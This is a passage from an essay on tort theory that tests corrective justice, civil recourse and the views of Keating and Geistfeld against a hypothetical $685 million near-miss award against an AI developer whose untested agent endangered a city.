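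Corrective justice is the theory that tort law exists to make a wrongdoer repair the wrong done to a particular victim. The idea goes back to Aristotle, and its best-known modern defender is Ernest Weinrib. In *Correlativity, Personality, and the Emerging Consensus on Corrective Justice*, Weinrib (2001) describes the two sides of a lawsuit as "doer and sufferer of the same injustice". On this view, whatever justifies taking money from the defendant must also justify giving it to the plaintiff. A company's wealth is therefore not a ground for liability, since it is no reason to pay this plaintiff instead of somebody else.

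The philosopher Arthur Ripstein starts from Kant's idea that people are entitled to use their own bodies and property independently of anyone else's choices. When someone violates that right, it continues as a claim against them. Ripstein's survey for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Theories of the Common Law of Torts*, gives the example of someone who carelessly damages the only bridge to an island. The bridge's owner can sue, but the island's shopkeepers can't, however much trade they lose, because they had no right to the bridge.

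In *The Practice of Corrective Justice*, Jules Coleman defends a broader version of corrective justice, in which whoever is responsible for another person's wrongful loss has a duty to repair it. He leaves the question of which losses are wrongful to a separate theory.

John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky agree that torts are wrongs against particular people, but their theory, civil recourse, explains the remedy differently. The state forbids victims to act against wrongdoers on their own, so it owes them a way to do so through the courts. The defendant has no duty to pay until the victim sues and wins. Damages need not match the loss, because their purpose is to let the victim hold the wrongdoer to account. Posner and Guido Calabresi, another founder of the economic analysis of torts, reply that this is true but empty, since every private lawsuit depends on someone having a power to sue.

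All five theorists think economists leave out the relationship between plaintiff and defendant. Posner treats the plaintiff as a private prosecutor, with damages as the reward for bringing the case. Weinrib objects that this gives one reason for the developer to pay and another for Maria to receive money, but no reason for the developer to pay Maria.

### The argument against the $685 million

1. Tort damages answer a wrong that the defendant did to the claimant.
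2. The danger to other people is not part of that wrong.
3. So any part of an award that reflects the danger to others is a penalty on behalf of the public.
4. A state should impose public penalties only with public law's safeguards, such as an offense defined in advance and a limit on the fine.
5. So courts should not make such awards in tort suits.

### Whether damages can exceed the claimant's loss

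Courts have long used damages to punish and deter. In *Wilkes v. Wood* (1763), the English politician John Wilkes sued an official who had searched his house under an unlawful warrant. The judge told the jury it could award damages "as a punishment to the guilty", to deter others from doing the same. Punitive damages are now very rare outside the United States. Ramakrishnan notes in *What Is a Tort?* (2026) that the economic view of tort won powerful support among elite American lawyers but little in other common-law countries.

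Some scholars conclude that tort law has more than one purpose. Simons (2024), who helped write the latest *Restatement*'s part on intentional injuries, thinks it may take several rights, principles and values to justify tort law. Rustad, in *Twenty-First-Century Tort Theories*, objects that civil recourse theory shrinks tort law's public purposes. Corrective justice theorists do not deny that lawsuits deter, and object only that deterrence can't explain why the money goes from this defendant to this plaintiff.

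But the jury in 1763 was punishing a wrong done to Wilkes himself. A civil recourse theorist could accept an award of much more than $5,000 if the developer had treated Maria's safety with contempt. The history therefore supports awarding more than the claimant's loss, but not basing the amount on the danger to other people.

### Whether the danger to others is part of the wrong

The danger to others does matter at one stage of Maria's case, when the court decides whether the defendant was negligent. Weinrib says that courts judge a defendant's care by the foreseeable danger to a group that includes the plaintiff. If the flaw could only have caused upset stomachs, skipping the test might have been reasonable. Skipping it was negligent because the flaw threatened 5,000 lives, even though Maria's own injury was slight.

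The old rule of "transferred intent" for intentional injuries also lets a victim recover for a wrong aimed at someone else. A person who shoots at one man and hits another is liable to the man he hit, as if that man had been the target. Weinrib's theory can't easily explain this rule, and Ramakrishnan calls it a fiction.

In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), three Supreme Court justices quoted a lower court's example, very like Maria's case, of a man who fires wildly into a crowd and breaks only a $10 pair of glasses. In that example, the jury could award thousands of dollars in punitive damages. This supports considering the harm that might have happened, but the award is much less than the value of the lives at risk.

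The Court set a clearer limit in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007). A jury had awarded a smoker's widow $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Court held 5–4 that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people who are not in the lawsuit, although it may consider the danger to them in judging how badly the company behaved. Only potential harm to the plaintiff counts toward the size of the award.

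Weil could answer that his award charges the developer for creating a risk and does not punish it for injuring strangers. That answer may not work, because nearly all of the risk fell on strangers. A legislature might not be able to fix this by raising punitive damages, because the ruling rests on the Constitution's guarantee of due process.

### Whether a public penalty needs a public procedure

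The company in Maria's suit lacks several protections it would normally have if it faced a $685 million fine. Maria can settle privately for any sum, without considering the rest of the city. The Constitution forbids excessive fines, but the Supreme Court held in *Browning-Ferris v. Kelco* (1989) that this limit does not apply to punitive damages when the state neither brought the suit nor shares the award. If a second resident had fallen ill the same night, another jury could have awarded another $685 million.

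These are good reasons to change the procedure, but they don't show that the developer should keep the money. A legislature could create a penalty for endangering the public, cap the total at the expected harm and send the money to the state. It could still rely on Maria to bring the case. The federal False Claims Act lets private people sue over fraud against the government and keep up to 30% of what they recover. Even a 1% share would give Maria $6.85 million, which is enough reason to sue.

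If the developer paid the same amount as a public penalty, its incentive to run the test would be the same. Because Weil already looks to legislatures, accepting the objection would mostly change who receives the money and what must be proved in court first. Unlike his award, a public penalty could also apply when an agent breaks into a database but damages nothing.

Legislatures have made much bigger changes to tort law. New Zealand replaced negligence suits for personal injury with public insurance, and most scholars accept that a state may do this.

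### Dividing the award among the people at risk

Another reply is that the developer wronged everyone it endangered. Each resident faced a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, a risk valued at $1,370 using the official value of a life. The total for 500,000 residents is exactly $685 million. If exposing someone to such a risk is itself a wrong, as Oberdiek argues, the whole sum consists of private claims. Maria would receive $6,370, and nobody would collect on anyone else's behalf.

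This reply answers the objection on its own terms, but Weinrib would not accept it. He thinks an injustice is complete only when the risk causes an injury, and most American courts refuse to compensate people for risk alone. The reply is also more practical for a danger to one city, where claims of $1,370 might support a class action, than for a danger so widely shared that each claim is worth a few cents.

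### Keating on injuries that money can't repair

Keating, the law professor who favors reducing grave risks as far as feasible, also works within the moral tradition but reaches a different conclusion. He argues in *Irreparable Injury and the Limits of the Law of Torts* that the duty not to injure people comes first, and that the duty to repair matters only after the first has been broken. Money can replace a broken walking stick, but it is a poor substitute for a leg and no substitute for a life. Tort law therefore protects people least against the injuries they have most reason to fear.

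He thinks other court remedies only partly make up for this. Punitive damages are for outrageous conduct, but a driver can kill someone by looking away for a split second. A judge can't forbid an accident, only the activity that leads to it, and a ban on mining would be worse than the accidents it prevented. He concludes that legislatures and agencies should set strict standards in advance.

Both points are weaker for AI developers than for drivers. Developers who skip a test have usually decided to do so and could have reconsidered, so punitive damages might reach more of the dangerous conduct. An injunction also need not stop the whole activity. Keating's main point still holds for catastrophes, because no later payment can repair a million deaths, whoever receives it.

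Keating answers economists who call such standards wasteful by arguing that a serious injury damages a person's ability to pursue any aim at all, while the value of most benefits depends on what someone happens to want. Ripstein objects that Keating is still balancing costs against benefits, only with a heavier weight on safety, and that the same balancing would make strangers perform easy rescues, which tort law does not require. This objection is a problem for Keating's theory of tort law, but it does little to weaken his case for regulation, since a legislature can require things that tort law does not.

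### Geistfeld on safety and money

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, would change the duty of care itself. *Reconciling Cost-Benefit Analysis with the Principle That Safety Matters More Than Money* (Geistfeld 2001) begins with a 1999 jury verdict of $4.9 billion against General Motors, later reduced to $1.2 billion. The jurors had seen a 1973 memo in which the company valued each life at $200,000 and calculated that deaths in fires after crashes cost it $2.40 per car.

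Geistfeld thinks the jurors' anger was based on a sound principle. He argues that when people have not agreed to a risk, their safety should count for more than the money a company would save by endangering them, because an injury disrupts a life more than spending money does. Ordinary negligence law gives the two equal weight and does not compensate the people who are killed. He would make up for this by requiring more care beforehand.

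The Hand formula does not require a developer to take a $30 million precaution that would prevent $20 million of expected harm. If the law counted the victims' safety at double its usual value, the precaution would be worth $40 million and the developer would have to take it. Geistfeld derives the extra weight from the compensation that victims would otherwise not receive, so the doubling is only an illustration.

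This proposal fits corrective justice well, because each person would have a right to greater care and Maria would still collect only for her own injury. But Geistfeld argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis treats people fairly in cases with many potential victims, and a catastrophe has many. His argument is therefore stronger for the neighbors of a dangerous laboratory than for a whole country. A stricter duty also doesn't increase what a company can lose, so a company with few assets might ignore it.

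In a 2011 article that Keating discusses, Geistfeld argued that a company may not choose to pay damages instead of taking reasonable care, and that punitive damages can enforce this duty where compensation falls short. This argument might justify a middle figure for Maria. If the test cost $2 million and a flawed agent had a 10% chance of hurting someone who would sue, an award of $20 million would cancel the developer's expected gain from skipping the test. Weinrib would still object that the developer's savings are not part of what it did to Maria.

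### Tort theorists on AI

Corrective justice requires a wrongdoer, who can be hard to identify when AI causes harm. Huberman (2020), in *Tort Law, Corrective Justice and the Problem of Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, considers machines whose learned behavior may injure someone even though no designer, manufacturer or user acted wrongfully. Under a fault-based theory, the victim may then have no claim against anyone.

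Spreading liability across everyone who supplied the system would solve this but compromise the theory somewhat. Sie says in *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation* that such proposals for medical AI often use tort law as a regulatory tool and stretch its principles too far. No-fault compensation would pay patients more reliably than lawsuits do, but it would deter a developer only if the developer's own contributions rose with the danger its system posed.

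Some harms from AI, such as defamation, raise no such difficulty for civil recourse, because the false statement wrongs the person it is about. Goldberg, reviewing an article about chatbots that make false and damaging statements about real people, mostly agreed that AI companies are much more exposed to defamation suits than search engines are (Volokh, *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"*).

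Ramakrishnan thinks justice between the parties is at the core of tort doctrine, but he writes in his article on frontier AI that preventing a biological catastrophe may "swamp" that concern. He adds that even someone who thinks tort law's only goal is justice between the parties could object to a rule that badly harmed outsiders, for example by keeping useful defensive tools off the market. His ranking of priorities is persuasive, but it doesn't show that Maria should get the $685 million, because a public penalty would prevent just as much harm.

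### Which proposals fit

| Proposal | Does it fit a view of torts as private wrongs? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for negligence | Yes | The developer repairs the wrong it did |
| A stricter duty of care | Yes | The developer owes the extra care to each person it endangers |
| Compulsory insurance | Yes | Victims collect what the developer already owes them |
| An injunction against a threatened injury | Yes | The court protects the person's right before anyone violates it |
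| Strict liability | Disputed | The developer may have done nothing wrong |
| Payment for the lost life itself | Disputed | The sum reflects the victim's own loss, but nobody can repay the dead |
| Liability for shareholders | Disputed | They own the company but did nothing to the victim themselves |
| Near-miss damages set by the danger to others | No | Most of the award concerns people other than the claimant |
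| Making rivals pay for a bankrupt developer | No | The rivals did nothing to the victim |

Strict liability has defenders within the moral tradition. George Fletcher argued in 1972 that people who impose one-sided risks on others should pay for the resulting harm, even if they were careful. Two drivers endanger each other about equally, but Maria poses no comparable danger to the developer whose agent runs her water supply. On this view, the developer owes her compensation because the risk was one-sided. Discouraging excessive dangerous activity, which is the economists' reason for strict liability, would be a welcome side effect.

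Legislatures could still adopt the proposals that don't fit these theories. The guaranty associations on which Friedman modeled his plan collect money from insurers that did nothing wrong. Those payments don't repair an injustice, and they don't need to, because legislatures created the associations to protect policyholders.
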